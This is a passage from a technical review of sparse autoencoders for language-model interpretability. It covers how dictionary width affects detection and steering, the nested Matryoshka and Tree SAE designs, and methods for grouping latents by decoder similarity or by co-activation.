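An eightfold increase in width added 3 points, nearly all of them in the step from 16,384 to 65,536 latents. This gain may be noise, since the main result of 62.6 had a spread of 4.4 points. The choice of latents made a much larger difference. When Li and colleagues picked them at random from the same SAE, the score was 50.6.

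Dictionary width may matter little to this method because it uses the latents as a checklist. If a wider SAE splits one kind of toxic request into three latents, the checklist gets two more items, but the new examples still cover that kind of request. A method that relies on one latent to represent the whole concept would not be protected from such splitting. The small effect of K doesn't contradict Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, since even the largest value, 40, is far below the 200 or so that worked best in their experiments.

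Li and colleagues chose 65,536 latents using a scaling rule that sets the width in proportion to the number of training tokens raised to the power 0.598. With 113 million tokens and a proportionality constant of 1, the rule gives about 65,000. Such a rule can help estimate how many latents the data will support, but it doesn't factor in how the latents will be used.

A test on steering gave a more mixed result. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, asked whether cheap statistics about a latent can predict how cleanly it will steer. The statistics include how close its decoder direction is to others, which latents fire alongside it, and which output tokens it favours directly. Duan measured two kinds of side effect:

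- Stability is how consistently steering changes the model's output from one context to the next. It is the average absolute cosine similarity between the change in each context and the mean change.
- Collateral is how many latents in a later layer move by more than a set amount, relative to the size of the effect on the output.

For Llama-3.1-8B, Duan ran the whole experiment with 32K-latent SAEs from Llama Scope, an open collection, and repeated it with 128K-latent ones. Both runs used the same layers, texts and steering strength, and each used 300 latents.

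Side effects were predictable at both widths. Averaged over eight measures, predictions from the statistics had a higher rank correlation with measured behaviour than predictions from firing frequency alone, by 0.45 at 32K and 0.42 at 128K. The improvement over predictions from activation strength fell more, from 0.39 at 32K to 0.27 at 128K.

The practical benefit was less consistent. Duan used the predictions to pick 25 latents that should steer cleanly and 25 that shouldn't, and tested both groups on new text. At 32K, the "clean" latents caused less collateral (0.21 against 0.28) but were no more stable. At 128K, the same method gave no statistically significant benefit on either measure. When Duan used a simpler prediction, based only on the output tokens each latent promotes, the selected latents were more stable but did not cause less collateral.

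With 25 latents per group, some of this change could be chance. At 128K the "clean" group scored higher on stability, 0.26 to 0.22, but the difference was not significant. The later-layer SAE used to count collateral also changed width, so the two collateral figures don't measure quite the same thing. Still, someone using only the 32K SAE might have concluded that this kind of screening reduces collateral in Llama, and the results from the wider SAE give little support for that conclusion.

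Many researchers choose a width by inspecting the latents. In *Med-SegLens*, Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026) trained SAEs on models that outline tumours in brain scans, and compared expansion factors (the number of latents divided by the number of activation dimensions) of 8, 16 and 32. They chose 16 because the latents at 8 were broad and hard to interpret, and many more at 32 were split or dead.

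Ahmed and colleagues adjusted latents in that SAE and corrected 70% of the segmentation failures they targeted, without retraining the model. But they compared widths only on reconstruction, dead latents and interpretability, so the comparison doesn't show whether the corrections would have worked as well at 8 or 32.

The 65,536 latents that Li and colleagues used are also 16 times the 4,096 dimensions of their model's activations. But the two projects arrived at this ratio for different reasons, so they are weak evidence for a general rule. The number of dimensions doesn't determine how many concepts a model represents or how finely a task needs to divide them.

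### Using several widths at once

A researcher can also train or download SAEs of two different widths and link their latents. The simplest way is to match each latent in the wider SAE to the closest latent in the narrower one, as in SAE stitching. A weekday latent in the narrower SAE would then become the parent of the Monday and Tuesday latents in the wider one. Gemma Scope suits this well because its SAEs for a given layer come in a range of widths and were all trained on the same kind of text.

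Matching latents across widths has to allow several children per parent. Ahmed and colleagues matched latents between SAEs trained on different groups of patients, requiring a strict one-to-one pairing in which the encoder and decoder directions agreed. This is a sensible way to find the same latent in two SAEs of equal size, but across widths it would match the weekday latent to a single day and leave the other days unmatched.

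A similarity threshold isn't enough on its own, since the useful cutoff varies from model to model. A second test is activation coverage, the share of tokens activating the child latent that also activate the parent. Coverage may work better between two SAEs than within one. In a single wide SAE, absorption can stop the weekday latent from firing on "Monday" tokens because the Monday latent fires instead. In a narrow SAE with no Monday latent, the weekday latent is more likely to keep firing on those tokens.

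Coverage also produces false positives. *Tree SAE* describes a latent that fired on about 20% of tokens and had no recognisable meaning, yet by coverage alone it was a perfect parent for most of the interpretable latents. Linking latents across widths would have the same problem, because Gemma Scope has very frequent latents at every width.

To remove such pairs, the paper adds a check on direction. For each child latent, the researchers train a linear probe to detect the tokens on which it fires and take the probe's direction, d*, as the true direction of the child's concept. The score of a pair is the smaller of two similarities:

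S = min(d* · d_child, d* · d_parent)

A pair scores well only if both latents help to reconstruct the child's concept. In one SAE, a parent latent fired on words like "today", "morning" and "weekdays". Two latents with narrower time-related meanings scored well as its children, while another, which fired on words like "Republican" and "Democrat", scored much lower despite perfect coverage. This check isn't specific to one design, so it could also help confirm links between two ordinary SAEs.

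#### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE contains several dictionaries of increasing size, each made up of the first m latents of the next. Every one of them must reconstruct the activation by itself. If M is the set of sizes and ĥ_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents, the main training loss is

L = Σ ‖h − ĥ_m‖², summed over m in M

Suppose the smallest dictionary has a bird latent but no penguin latent. If the bird latent doesn't fire on penguins, a later latent can still correct the full reconstruction, but the smallest dictionary's reconstruction still has a large error on every penguin token. The loss includes that error, so training pushes the bird latent to keep firing on penguins. Broad concepts therefore tend to stay in the early latents, and the later ones add detail.

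In *SAEBench*, Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B had much less splitting and absorption than other designs, and they were at or near the top in sparse probing and targeted concept removal. However, their smallest dictionary is itself a narrow SAE, so it should be prone to hedging. If it has no penguin latent, training can pull the bird latent toward penguins, as in the one-latent example. The researcher also still has to choose the nested sizes, and training takes more compute because it involves several reconstructions.

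To find out which latents in such an SAE are worth keeping, Martin-Linares and Ling trained a 65,000-latent Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B seven times. After each run, they estimated how much each latent in the smallest dictionary affected the model's next-token predictions, and kept the fewest latents that together accounted for 90% of the total effect. The next run started with those latents' encoder directions frozen and everything else reset.

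Only 197 latents were in the selected set after both of the last two runs. SAEs built around them improved on several *SAEBench* measures. This suggests that a small core of useful latents can carry over from one SAE to another. But freezing the encoder directions made it easier for a latent to be selected again, so 197 isn't the number of latents that seven independent runs would all select.

#### Tree SAEs

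Tree SAEs build the parent-child links into the SAE itself. The latents are arranged in levels, and each latent above the first level may have an assigned parent in a lower level. A latent with a parent can fire only if the parent does. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the loss sums the reconstruction error after each level, which pushes the parent to account for part of the child's concept.

By Dorrell's analysis, an optimal ordinary SAE can't contain such pairs. The tree keeps them by changing what training rewards.

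A fixed tree would waste many latents, because some would be stuck under parents that rarely fire. During training, the algorithm therefore moves child latents that haven't fired for 10 million tokens to parents with a large accumulated error. A parent's accumulated error can be large because it fires often or because the SAE reconstructs its tokens badly.

At an L0 of 80, a four-level Tree SAE matched or beat a TopK SAE and a four-level Matryoshka SAE on splitting, absorption, effect on next-token prediction, and the share of false parent-child pairs. The last comparison is biased towards the Tree SAE because its test for false pairs uses the same coverage and direction conditions that the Tree SAE is designed to promote.

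A tree also allows each latent only one parent, but a penguin latent could reasonably belong under both "bird" and "Antarctica". A tree can't represent merging latents either, and Bricken and colleagues found that latents sometimes merge as an SAE widens. A model may have a hierarchy of concepts even if its latents show no links, because some SAE designs, such as matching-pursuit SAEs, discourage related latents from firing together.

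### A procedure for choosing

The first step is to choose the task and how to score it, before looking at any latents. Detection needs a set of labelled texts that includes unusual cases, because absorption often stops a general latent from firing on specific examples. For steering, the score should include side effects and fluency as well as success.

The next step is to try several L0 values at each of two or three widely spaced widths, including an L0 above 100 if one is available. For the 9B Gemma 2 model, widths of 16,384, 65,536 and 262,144 latents would be reasonable. Gemma Scope includes SAEs with different sparsity levels at each width, so the sweep may not require any training for the models it covers. Someone who trains SAEs from scratch can also compute the average decoder similarity to rule out L0 values that are clearly too low.

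Comparisons between widths should also test more than one latent per SAE. If a wide SAE splits a concept across four latents, its best single latent will score lower than a narrow SAE's, even when the four together score higher. Scoring the best one, four and sixteen latents at each width would show whether an SAE lacks the concept or splits it.

Three widths, three L0 values and three group sizes make 27 combinations, and the best score among them will be partly luck. It's safer to use one part of the labelled data to pick latents, a second to pick the combination, and a third for the final score. If the leading combinations are too close to separate, the narrower SAE is usually better because it has fewer latents to label and more examples of each.

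The last step is to repeat the analysis at another width. The same latents won't be there, so the researcher has to rebuild the group from scratch and check whether it fires on the same texts and has the same effect on the model. A finding that appears at only one width could still be real, as the "make sure" latent was in GPT-2 Small, but the evidence then has to come from outside the dictionary, for example from a linear probe trained on labelled text.

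## Grouping latents by the direction they write

Comparing decoder directions takes less compute than any other way of grouping a dictionary's latents. The directions are stored in the SAE's weights, so comparing them requires no text and no runs of the language model. Meta-SAEs also use only the decoder directions, but they break latents into parts instead of grouping them.

### From directions to groups

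The first step is to scale every decoder direction to length 1 and compute the cosine similarity of each pair. An SAE with 65,536 latents has about 2.1 billion pairs. Storing the full table takes about 17 gigabytes, so it is easier to keep only each latent's closest neighbours. The sign of the cosine matters because activations in an ordinary SAE can't be negative, so two latents with a cosine near −1 push the model in opposite directions.

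The simplest way to turn similarities into groups is to link every pair of latents above a minimum cosine and treat each connected component, meaning all the latents that a chain of links can reach, as one group. Another rule links each latent to its k nearest neighbours. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) combines the two rules for an SAE with 65,536 latents on the open model Mistral-7B. This produced about 2,700 clusters of 2 to 1,000 latents, including one for days of the week.

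Spectral clustering treats the similarities as a weighted network and cuts it where the links are weak. Hierarchical clustering starts with every latent on its own and keeps merging the two closest groups. Its single-linkage form measures the distance between two groups by their closest members, and stopping at a given cosine yields the same groups as the threshold rule.

HDBSCAN looks for dense regions separated by sparse ones. As scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, documents it, the algorithm first finds each point's core distance c, the distance to its nth-nearest neighbour, counting the point itself. It then replaces the distance between a and b with

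max(c(a), c(b), distance(a, b))

A latent with few close neighbours has a large core distance, so HDBSCAN treats it as far from every other latent, even one right beside it. HDBSCAN then tries every distance cutoff and keeps the clusters that persist over a wide range of cutoffs.

These methods differ most in how they treat a latent that belongs nowhere:

| Method | Main setting | A latent that belongs nowhere |
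|---|---|---|
| Threshold and connected components | Minimum cosine | Stays alone |
| Nearest neighbours | Number of neighbours | Joins its neighbours, however distant, unless there is also a threshold |
| Spectral clustering | Number of clusters | Goes into a cluster anyway |
| Hierarchical clustering | Where merging stops | Stays alone if merging stops early enough |
| HDBSCAN | Minimum cluster size | Counts as noise |

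Forcing a latent into a group does little harm in a broad map of the dictionary, but it matters when someone plans to steer with every member of the group.

### How much similarity chance can produce

Any cutoff needs a baseline, since some pairs among billions will look similar by luck. *Llama Scope* (2024), which presents a collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, gives a threshold for F latents in D dimensions:

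ε = √(12 ln F / D)

For two random directions, the probability that their cosine exceeds ε in absolute value is at most about 4·exp(−ε²D/4), which is 4/F³ for this choice of ε. There are about F²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair's cosine exceeds ε in absolute value is at most about 2/F.

Liu and colleagues applied the formula to an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions. With about 65,000 latents, ln F is 11.1, and ε is √(133/2304), or 0.24. If the directions were random, the chance of finding any pair above 0.24 would be about 1 in 33,000.

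The bound is loose. For the two SAE widths in *Llama Scope* it gives 0.174 and 0.186, but the highest cosines among the same numbers of randomly generated directions were only 0.09 and 0.10. A similar calculation for the Gemma SAE gives a highest chance cosine of about 0.13. A pair with a cosine of 0.2 is therefore very unlikely to be a coincidence, even though it falls below the threshold.

In a small model, the bound can exclude almost all latents. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) reports an average cosine of 0.258 between a latent and its nearest neighbour, in an SAE trained on all layers of GPT-2 Small at once. Random directions would give about 0.15. With 49,152 latents in 768 dimensions, the bound is 0.41, so most latents would have no neighbour above it.

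A cosine above the threshold also doesn't show that two latents share a meaning. It only rules out that their directions are independent and random, which is rarely plausible in a trained SAE. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and latents that reconstruct them can share those directions for many reasons. The multi-layer SAEs had more high cosines than random vectors across the whole dictionary, not just within obvious families.

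Latents that write in similar directions often have related meanings. *Llama Scope* started from a latent for historical events that harmed humanity and collected its nearest neighbours in three SAEs. All 36 latents in the resulting set concerned things like wars, pandemics or natural disasters, and the lowest cosine similarity was 0.28. The paper still cautions that cosine similarity doesn't directly measure similarity of meaning.

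### What HDBSCAN found

*HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters* (Lim, Tantia and Sinem, 2024) clustered the decoder directions of SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B one layer at a time, using cosine similarity to measure distance. Its layer-by-layer maps of the clusters used a minimum cluster size of 3, a distance parameter of 0.3, and three neighbours to define a dense region.

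Most latents ended up as noise. The share was above 90% at every layer of Gemma-2-2B and about 65% even at the best layer of GPT-2 Small. Lim and colleagues had hoped the noise group would collect uninteresting latents, such as those that fire on the marker at the start of a text, but it was far too large for that. A latent's absence from every cluster is therefore weak evidence that it has no siblings.

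The clusters they describe are easy to interpret. One in the first layer of GPT-2 Small held 17 latents for compass directions, including separate ones for "northern" and "southern". Another held eight latents for days of the week and "Yesterday". When the researchers projected the directions of these eight latents onto two dimensions, they saw the circular arrangement that *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* had found for days of the week.

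A third cluster held five latents for different uses of the word "side", and a fourth covered "points" in the sense of percentages, scores and directions. The latents in both clusters share a word but not a concept, so someone looking for medical side effects, for example, would not want the rest of the "side" cluster.

Lim and colleagues chose these examples by hand from more than a thousand clusters in some layers, and they don't report what fraction of all clusters made sense. They had also tried k-means and hierarchical clustering, with mixed results. The post is good evidence that decoder directions alone can recover some families, but it doesn't show how many families HDBSCAN misses.

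### Redundancy, and latents trained as a group

If several latents divide up one concept, their directions may fit into fewer dimensions than there are latents. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured this in two published SAEs. For Mistral-7B, they linked latents with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 and treated each connected component as a cluster. For GPT-2, they used spectral clustering. In each cluster of more than three latents, they counted the principal components (the directions of greatest variation) needed to explain 80% of the variance among the decoder directions.

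The median ratio of latents to dimensions was 1.67 for Mistral-7B and 2.18 for GPT-2. For example, a cluster of five latents that needs three dimensions has a ratio of 1.67.

Part of this comes from the measure. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average direction first, so n equally similar latents vary in n − 1 dimensions, and about 0.8(n − 1) of those dimensions explain 80% of the variance. Six such latents would have a ratio of 1.5 and ten would have 1.25, even without any lower-dimensional structure. The Mistral figure is only modestly above these ratios. The GPT-2 figure is stronger evidence of such structure, but it comes from a different clustering method, so it doesn't show that GPT-2's SAE is more redundant.

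The extra latents usually aren't copies, either. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found that nearest-neighbour cosines in SAEs were well above chance, but few latents had a near-duplicate. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97. Some apparent redundancy is also unavoidable when activations can't be negative, because it then takes at least three directions to reach every point of a plane.

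Dalili and Mahdavi argue that this kind of splitting happens when a concept takes up several dimensions but only a few latents can fire for it. Suppose the months lie on a circle of radius t, and only one latent may fire on each token. Each latent reconstructs points close to its own line, so halving the permitted error ε doubles the number of latents required. For a concept that fills d dimensions, with at most k < d latents active at once, they prove that the number of latents must be at least

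C · (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where C doesn't depend on ε. Once d latents can fire together, d directions are enough, although the older sparsity penalty still rewards extra ones.

Their alternative, SASA, trains latents in groups from the start. For each group, the encoder computes r numbers, which can be positive or negative. SASA keeps the s groups whose numbers form the longest vectors and sets the rest to zero. Every latent in a kept group contributes to the reconstruction, so training doesn't push the SAE to use as few of them as possible. A further penalty shrinks unneeded dimensions in each group.

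For GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi trained 4,096 groups of six latents, with 20 groups active on each token. They compared this with three ordinary designs that had the same total number of latents and the same L0 of 120. The tests on concepts used ten families, such as weekdays, countries and colours:

| Measure | SASA | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Average absorption across families (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
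| Accuracy at identifying the family member, such as which weekday | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Model's predictive performance retained | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Accuracy of predictions from a written explanation | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The absorption test favoured SASA because it counted a whole SASA group as one unit but counted ordinary latents individually. SASA still had the lowest average absorption in a first-letter test that scored individual latents in every design, at 11.3% against 21.7% for the next best. At an L0 of 60, though, one ordinary design did slightly better. The nested Matryoshka SAE had the most first-letter absorption, at 37.5%, although the same type of SAE did well on absorption in *SAEBench*. Its advantage in *SAEBench* may depend on the model or the training settings.

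Each design could use at most six latents to identify the family member, picked for how well they detected the family as a whole. This puts an ordinary SAE at a disadvantage, because its best latent for detecting weekdays may not distinguish Monday from Tuesday. With 24 latents, the gap narrowed to 8.1 percentage points (94.8% against 86.7%).

SASA groups can also steer a language model. Dalili and Mahdavi added a vector from the month group to Mistral-7B's activations. This raised the probability of a month being the next word from 5.6% to 78.7%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

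A SASA group may not match a concept a person would choose. One GPT-2 group responded to days, months, years and seasons, with each type in its own region of the group's six dimensions. This group would be too broad for someone interested only in weekdays. The lower explanation score may reflect the same problem, since one description has to cover everything in the group. SASA also requires training a new SAE, whereas clustering works on any published one.

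### Chaining

Connected components can join latents that write in very different directions. If A and B have a cosine of 0.5, and so do B and C, the angle between A and C can be as large as 120 degrees, a cosine of −0.5. If the parts of A and C orthogonal to B are also orthogonal to each other, the cosine between A and C is 0.25. With a third such link, from C to D, the cosine between A and D is 0.125, below the chance threshold of 0.18 for the Mistral SAE.

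The Mistral clusters in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* depended heavily on the cosine threshold. A low threshold merged all the latents into one cluster, and a high one left each latent on its own. The weekday cluster appeared only in between, over a range the paper describes as reasonably stable. The number of neighbours made little difference.

Complete linkage, another form of hierarchical clustering, avoids chains by comparing the two least similar members of each pair of groups. But it can also split real families, such as latents arranged around a circle. Latents on opposite sides of the circle can have very different directions and be connected only through the latents between them. The scikit-learn documentation notes a similar trade-off for single linkage, which performs badly on noisy data but can find groups that aren't round.

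Another method groups latents that share a low-dimensional subspace, even if some pairs aren't similar. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) divides decoder directions into 512 or 768 groups so that each group lies close to its own subspace, then keeps the groups that need at least three dimensions. This can keep latents for opposite sides of a circle in the same group. It also assigns every latent to a group, so a later step has to remove the ones that don't belong.

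### Similar directions, unrelated meanings

Liu and colleagues list the neighbours of several latents that one method selected for making Gemma-2-2B less toxic. One of these latents is labelled "discussions about differing perspectives and values in relationships". Its two listed neighbours have cosines of 0.54 and 0.44, far above the threshold of 0.24, but their labels are about women's health issues in the workplace and programming errors, respectively. The labels are short descriptions from a public database and could be wrong. Still, someone who relied on the cosines alone would have no reason to doubt this group.

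One possible cause of several latents writing in similar directions is a direction that dominates the model's activations. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten models in which a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance at a middle layer. This direction comes from massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at certain tokens. An SAE can reconstruct it with one latent that points along it or with several that each point partly along it.

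Delisle and Tan call the latents in the second case tiles, and found between 38 and 106 of them in each SAE. Almost none had a match when they retrained the SAE from a different random start. If two tiles each have a squared cosine of 0.3 with the dominant direction, that direction alone contributes 0.3 to their cosine similarity, which is above the chance threshold for a model with 4,096 dimensions. The other components of the tiles' directions may add to that similarity or partly cancel it, but the shared dominant direction isn't evidence of a shared concept.

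To avoid this, Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on activations from which they had removed the dominant direction. For an existing SAE, a researcher could remove that direction from the decoder directions before comparing them. This wouldn't correct other sources of false similarity, such as the mixing of concepts in an SAE whose L0 is too low.

### Related meanings, dissimilar directions

The same list from Liu and colleagues shows the opposite error. A latent for "expressions of strong frustration or anger" has neighbours for profanity and for strong negative reactions, with cosines of 0.20 and 0.19. A strict threshold of 0.24 would separate these three but keep the latents about relationships and programming errors together.

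Widening an SAE can make the problem worse. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) selects the best latent for each of 23 prefixes that begin with "a", such as "ac" and "ak", in two SAEs for Gemini. The median cosine between these latents was 0.144 with 32,768 latents and 0.008 with 131,072. The wider SAE also allowed twice as many latents to fire at once, so width may not explain the whole drop. But at 0.008, cosine similarity gives no sign that a typical pair is related.

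Cosine similarity also misses many causal links. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in Pythia-160M, a small open model, where two latents together predicted a third in the next layer. One came from the activations entering that layer and the other from the output of its MLP, the part of the layer that processes each token separately. They then removed the MLP latent's contribution and counted the effect as strong if the third latent's value changed by at least two standard deviations.

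In 88% of the 38,125 strong cases, the third latent's cosines with the other two were both below 0.7, and in 62% they were both below 0.4. In Gemma-3-4B, where Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates, both cosines were below 0.7 in 54% of strong cases.

High similarity still predicted strong effects. In Pythia, the effect was strong 70% of the time when the MLP latent and the third latent had a cosine of at least 0.7, compared with 14.5% across all candidates. These links are between layers rather than between related latents in one SAE, but they suggest that a high cosine is decent evidence of a relationship, while two latents with a low cosine may still be related.

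### Comparing directions with text

Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, compared decoder clusters with clusters based on text, using 2,048 latents from a GPT-2 Small SAE. For each latent, they built a graph of the tokens that often appeared near its strong activations, linking those that appeared together. They grouped the latents into ten clusters by graph similarity, and did the same by decoder cosine similarity and by counts of each latent's most common tokens.

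To score the clusters, they labelled each latent by the characters in its tokens, mainly as symbolic (punctuation, digits and spaces) or alphabetic. Overall purity is the share of latents whose label matches the most common label in their cluster. Alphabetic purity is the average purity of the clusters in which alphabetic latents are the most common type, or zero if there are none:

| Clusters based on | Overall purity | Alphabetic purity |
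|---|---|---|
| Token graphs | 0.760 | 0.516 |
| Decoder cosines | 0.754 | 0.000 |
| Token counts | 0.854 | 0.749 |

The zero means only that none of the ten decoder clusters was mostly alphabetic. Decoder cosines didn't necessarily misplace every alphabetic latent. Symbolic latents seem to have been the most common type in all ten clusters. If so, 0.754 is the share of symbolic latents in the sample, and putting all 2,048 latents in one cluster would have given the same score.

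The token graphs did little better overall. They produced one alphabetic cluster of 161 latents, of which barely half were alphabetic, and that cluster disappeared when the researchers made the links directed. The text was also artificial, with about 79,000 tokens generated from templates. Ten clusters of around 200 latents are far coarser than a family like the days of the week, which decoder directions can recover, and a character type isn't a concept. The test does show that text can reveal groupings that decoder directions miss, but counting tokens revealed them better than the graphs did.

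## Grouping latents by when they fire

Grouping latents by co-activation requires running the model and the SAE over a large body of text and recording where each latent fires. This takes more compute than comparing decoder directions, but it can link latents whose directions are dissimilar.

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) proves that, in SAEs that reconstruct activations perfectly, two latents can be identical by one kind of similarity and completely dissimilar by the other. For example, an SAE could split one latent into two that share a decoder direction but fire on different halves of the inputs. Their cosine similarity would be 1, but they would never fire together. Two latents can also have orthogonal decoder directions and always fire together.

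### From firing records to groups

Most co-activation methods follow the same steps:

1. Mark each latent as firing or silent on each unit of text, such as a token or a document.
2. Count how often each pair of latents fires together.
3. Turn the counts into scores that allow for how often each latent fires, since a latent that fires on half of all tokens will fire alongside almost everything.
4. Keep the highest-scoring pairs as links.
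5. Look for groups of closely linked latents.

Bhalla and colleagues used this approach on an SAE with about 65,000 latents, trained on a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. They scored pairs by mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether one latent fired reduces the uncertainty about the other:

MI(g, h) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The sum runs over the four combinations of a and b, where 1 means firing and 0 means silent. The term p(a, b) is the share of text samples in which latent g is in state a and latent h is in state b. Mutual information is zero when the latents fire independently. To make pairs comparable, they divided the mutual information by √(H_g H_h), where H is a latent's entropy, the uncertainty about whether it fires. For a latent that fires on a fraction p of samples, H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). The normalised score is 1 if two latents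 always fire together.

They kept the top 1% of pairs. With 65,536 latents, that is about 21 million links, or roughly 650 per latent. Because the cutoff is relative, it would keep just as many links even if few latents were related. Most of the sorting therefore happens in the last step, where they used the Leiden algorithm.

Leiden looks for groups with more link weight inside them than chance would produce. In its most common form, it tries to maximise a quantity called modularity:

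Q = (1/2W) Σ (w_ij − s_i s_j / 2W)

The sum covers all ordered pairs of latents in the same group. w_ij is the weight of the link between i and j, s_i is the total weight of latent i's links, and W is the total weight of all links. The term s_i s_j / 2W is the expected weight between i and j if the links were shuffled at random. Leiden moves latents between groups as long as this raises Q, splits groups that are poorly connected internally, then treats each group as a single node and repeats. Two dense groups joined by a few links can stay separate, whereas the connected components method in the previous section would merge them.

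Bhalla and colleagues dropped groups with fewer than four latents and used the remaining 814 to audit training data. This minimum size removes many accidental groups, but it would also remove a real family as small as the three base64 latents.

Latents that fire very rarely or very often cause problems for any method that groups latents by when they fire. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) records which of 384 latents fire on each of 106,360 driving scenes and keeps only those that fire on between 0.5% and 50% of the scenes. Latents below that range fire too rarely to estimate a correlation, and those above it give little information about any particular scene. The filter removed 126 latents, 125 of them for firing too rarely. The same lower limit, applied to tokens, would remove most latents in a large language-model SAE. If 128 of 65,536 latents are active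 on each token, the average latent fires on only 0.2% of tokens.

### Parents, children and siblings

Suppose a parent latent fires on 1% of tokens, and a child latent fires on 0.5%, always alongside the parent. Measured in bits, the child's entropy is 0.0454 and the parent's is 0.0808. On tokens where the parent is silent, the child is certain to be silent too. On tokens where the parent fires, the child is equally likely to fire or not, which leaves one bit of uncertainty on 1% of tokens, or 0.01 bits on average. The mutual information is therefore 0.0454 − 0.01 = 0.0354 bits, and the normalised score is

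0.0354 / √(0.0454 × 0.0808) ≈ 0.585

Two siblings that each fire on 1% of tokens, but never on the same one, have a normalised score of about 0.002. Unrelated latents that fire this often would share about one token in 10,000 by chance. Sharing none is hardly different, so you learn very little about one sibling from knowing that the other fired.

Token-level co-activation therefore finds parents with their children but misses siblings that exclude each other. It also misses a parent and child if absorption stops the parent from firing on any of the child's tokens. Each then fires on a separate 0.5% of tokens, and their score falls from 0.585 to 0.0008. Even without absorption, a very specific child that fires on 0.01% of tokens, always with the parent, scores only 0.06 because it accounts for so little of the parent's firing.

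Comparing the latents' effects one input at a time doesn't solve the problem. Suvorikova and colleagues describe a causal similarity measure that compares how the model's output changes when each latent is switched off on the same input. If two latents never fire together, at least one of those changes is always zero, so their similarity is zero even if both push the output in the same direction.

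Counting firings by document instead of by token helps group related latents. Suppose 1% of documents contain base64, the letter latent and the digit latent each fire in 0.9% of documents, and both fire in 0.8%. The two latents may never fire on the same token, but their normalised mutual information across documents is 0.79. Bhalla and colleagues count firings per text sample, so their method can put such latents in the same group.

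The unit of text matters more here than the choice of score. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, define several alternatives. The Jaccard score divides the number of units where both latents fire by the number where at least one does. The overlap coefficient divides it by the number where the rarer latent fires, and the phi coefficient is the correlation between the two firing records. For the examples above, the scores are:

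| Pair | Normalised mutual information | Jaccard | Overlap | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and child, by token | 0.585 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Siblings, by token | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Base64 siblings, by document | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Counting by document can give latents for different concepts a high score because they share a topic. Long documents also make firing less informative. If a latent fires on 0.2% of tokens, spread evenly, it will fire somewhere in 86% of 1,000-token documents but only 40% of 256-token passages. Real latents fire in bursts, which lowers both percentages, but firing is still more informative in shorter passages.

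Li and colleagues counted how often latents fired together in passages of 256 tokens, using 50,000 documents and a Gemma-2-2B SAE with about 16,000 latents. They then applied spectral clustering to the phi coefficients between pairs of latents. When they asked for two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. When they asked for three, the prose group split into one for dialogue and short messages and one for scientific papers. These groups are far too broad to serve as families, largely because they asked for so few.

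They also checked whether latents that fire in the same passages write in similar directions. Groups based on co-activation matched groups based on decoder directions far better than chance, and phi gave the closest match of the five scores they tried. The two kinds of similarity are therefore related in practice, at least at this coarse scale, although in theory they could be completely unrelated.

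The 814 groups are much finer, but some still form around a topic. One covers discussions of Judaism and Christianity, including scripture, doctrine and worship. It may be useful for finding out what a dataset is about, but it is too broad for changing how a model talks about scripture.

### Families with a parent or a hub

A parent can bring siblings together even if they never fire on the same token, because each of them is linked to the parent. The original feature families of O'Neill and colleagues work this way. Because they had one vector per abstract, they didn't have to choose between tokens and documents. They kept only latents whose labels predicted their firing well, then calculated

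C_ij / f_i

where C_ij is the number of abstracts on which latents i and j both fire and f_i is the number on which i fires. They dropped links below 0.1 and built a maximum spanning tree, which connects the latents through their strongest links without forming any loops. Each link in the tree points from the more frequent latent to the rarer one, so a family is a general latent together with everything below it. To find smaller and overlapping families, they removed the parents and repeated the process, for three rounds in all.

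A typical family had five to seven latents. In astronomy, children fired with their parent about 7 to 12 times as often as with each other, depending on the SAE. The parent-child pattern was much weaker in computer science, where the ratio was only 1.2 to 3.5. Between 23% and 41% of latents belonged to a family whose overall description also predicted firing well. The method always points links from frequent latents to rare ones, so the direction of a link isn't evidence that one concept includes the other.

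Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom (2024) looked for groups of latents that fire on the same tokens, in SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. They scored pairs of latents by Jaccard similarity and raised the cutoff until the largest connected group had at most 200 latents. In Gemma, they first had to exclude special tokens such as the start-of-text marker, because so many latents fired together on them that the resulting cutoff was very high.

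Many of the groups Clarke and colleagues examined had a hub, a latent linked to several others that were not strongly linked to one another. One group in the first layer of GPT-2 Small contained a hub and seven latents that each fired on one day of the week. GPT-2 has separate tokens for "Monday" with and without a space in front, and the hub fired alongside the matching day's latent when there was no space. The hub seemed to be another latent for Tuesday when viewed alone, and its role became clear only when they examined the whole group.

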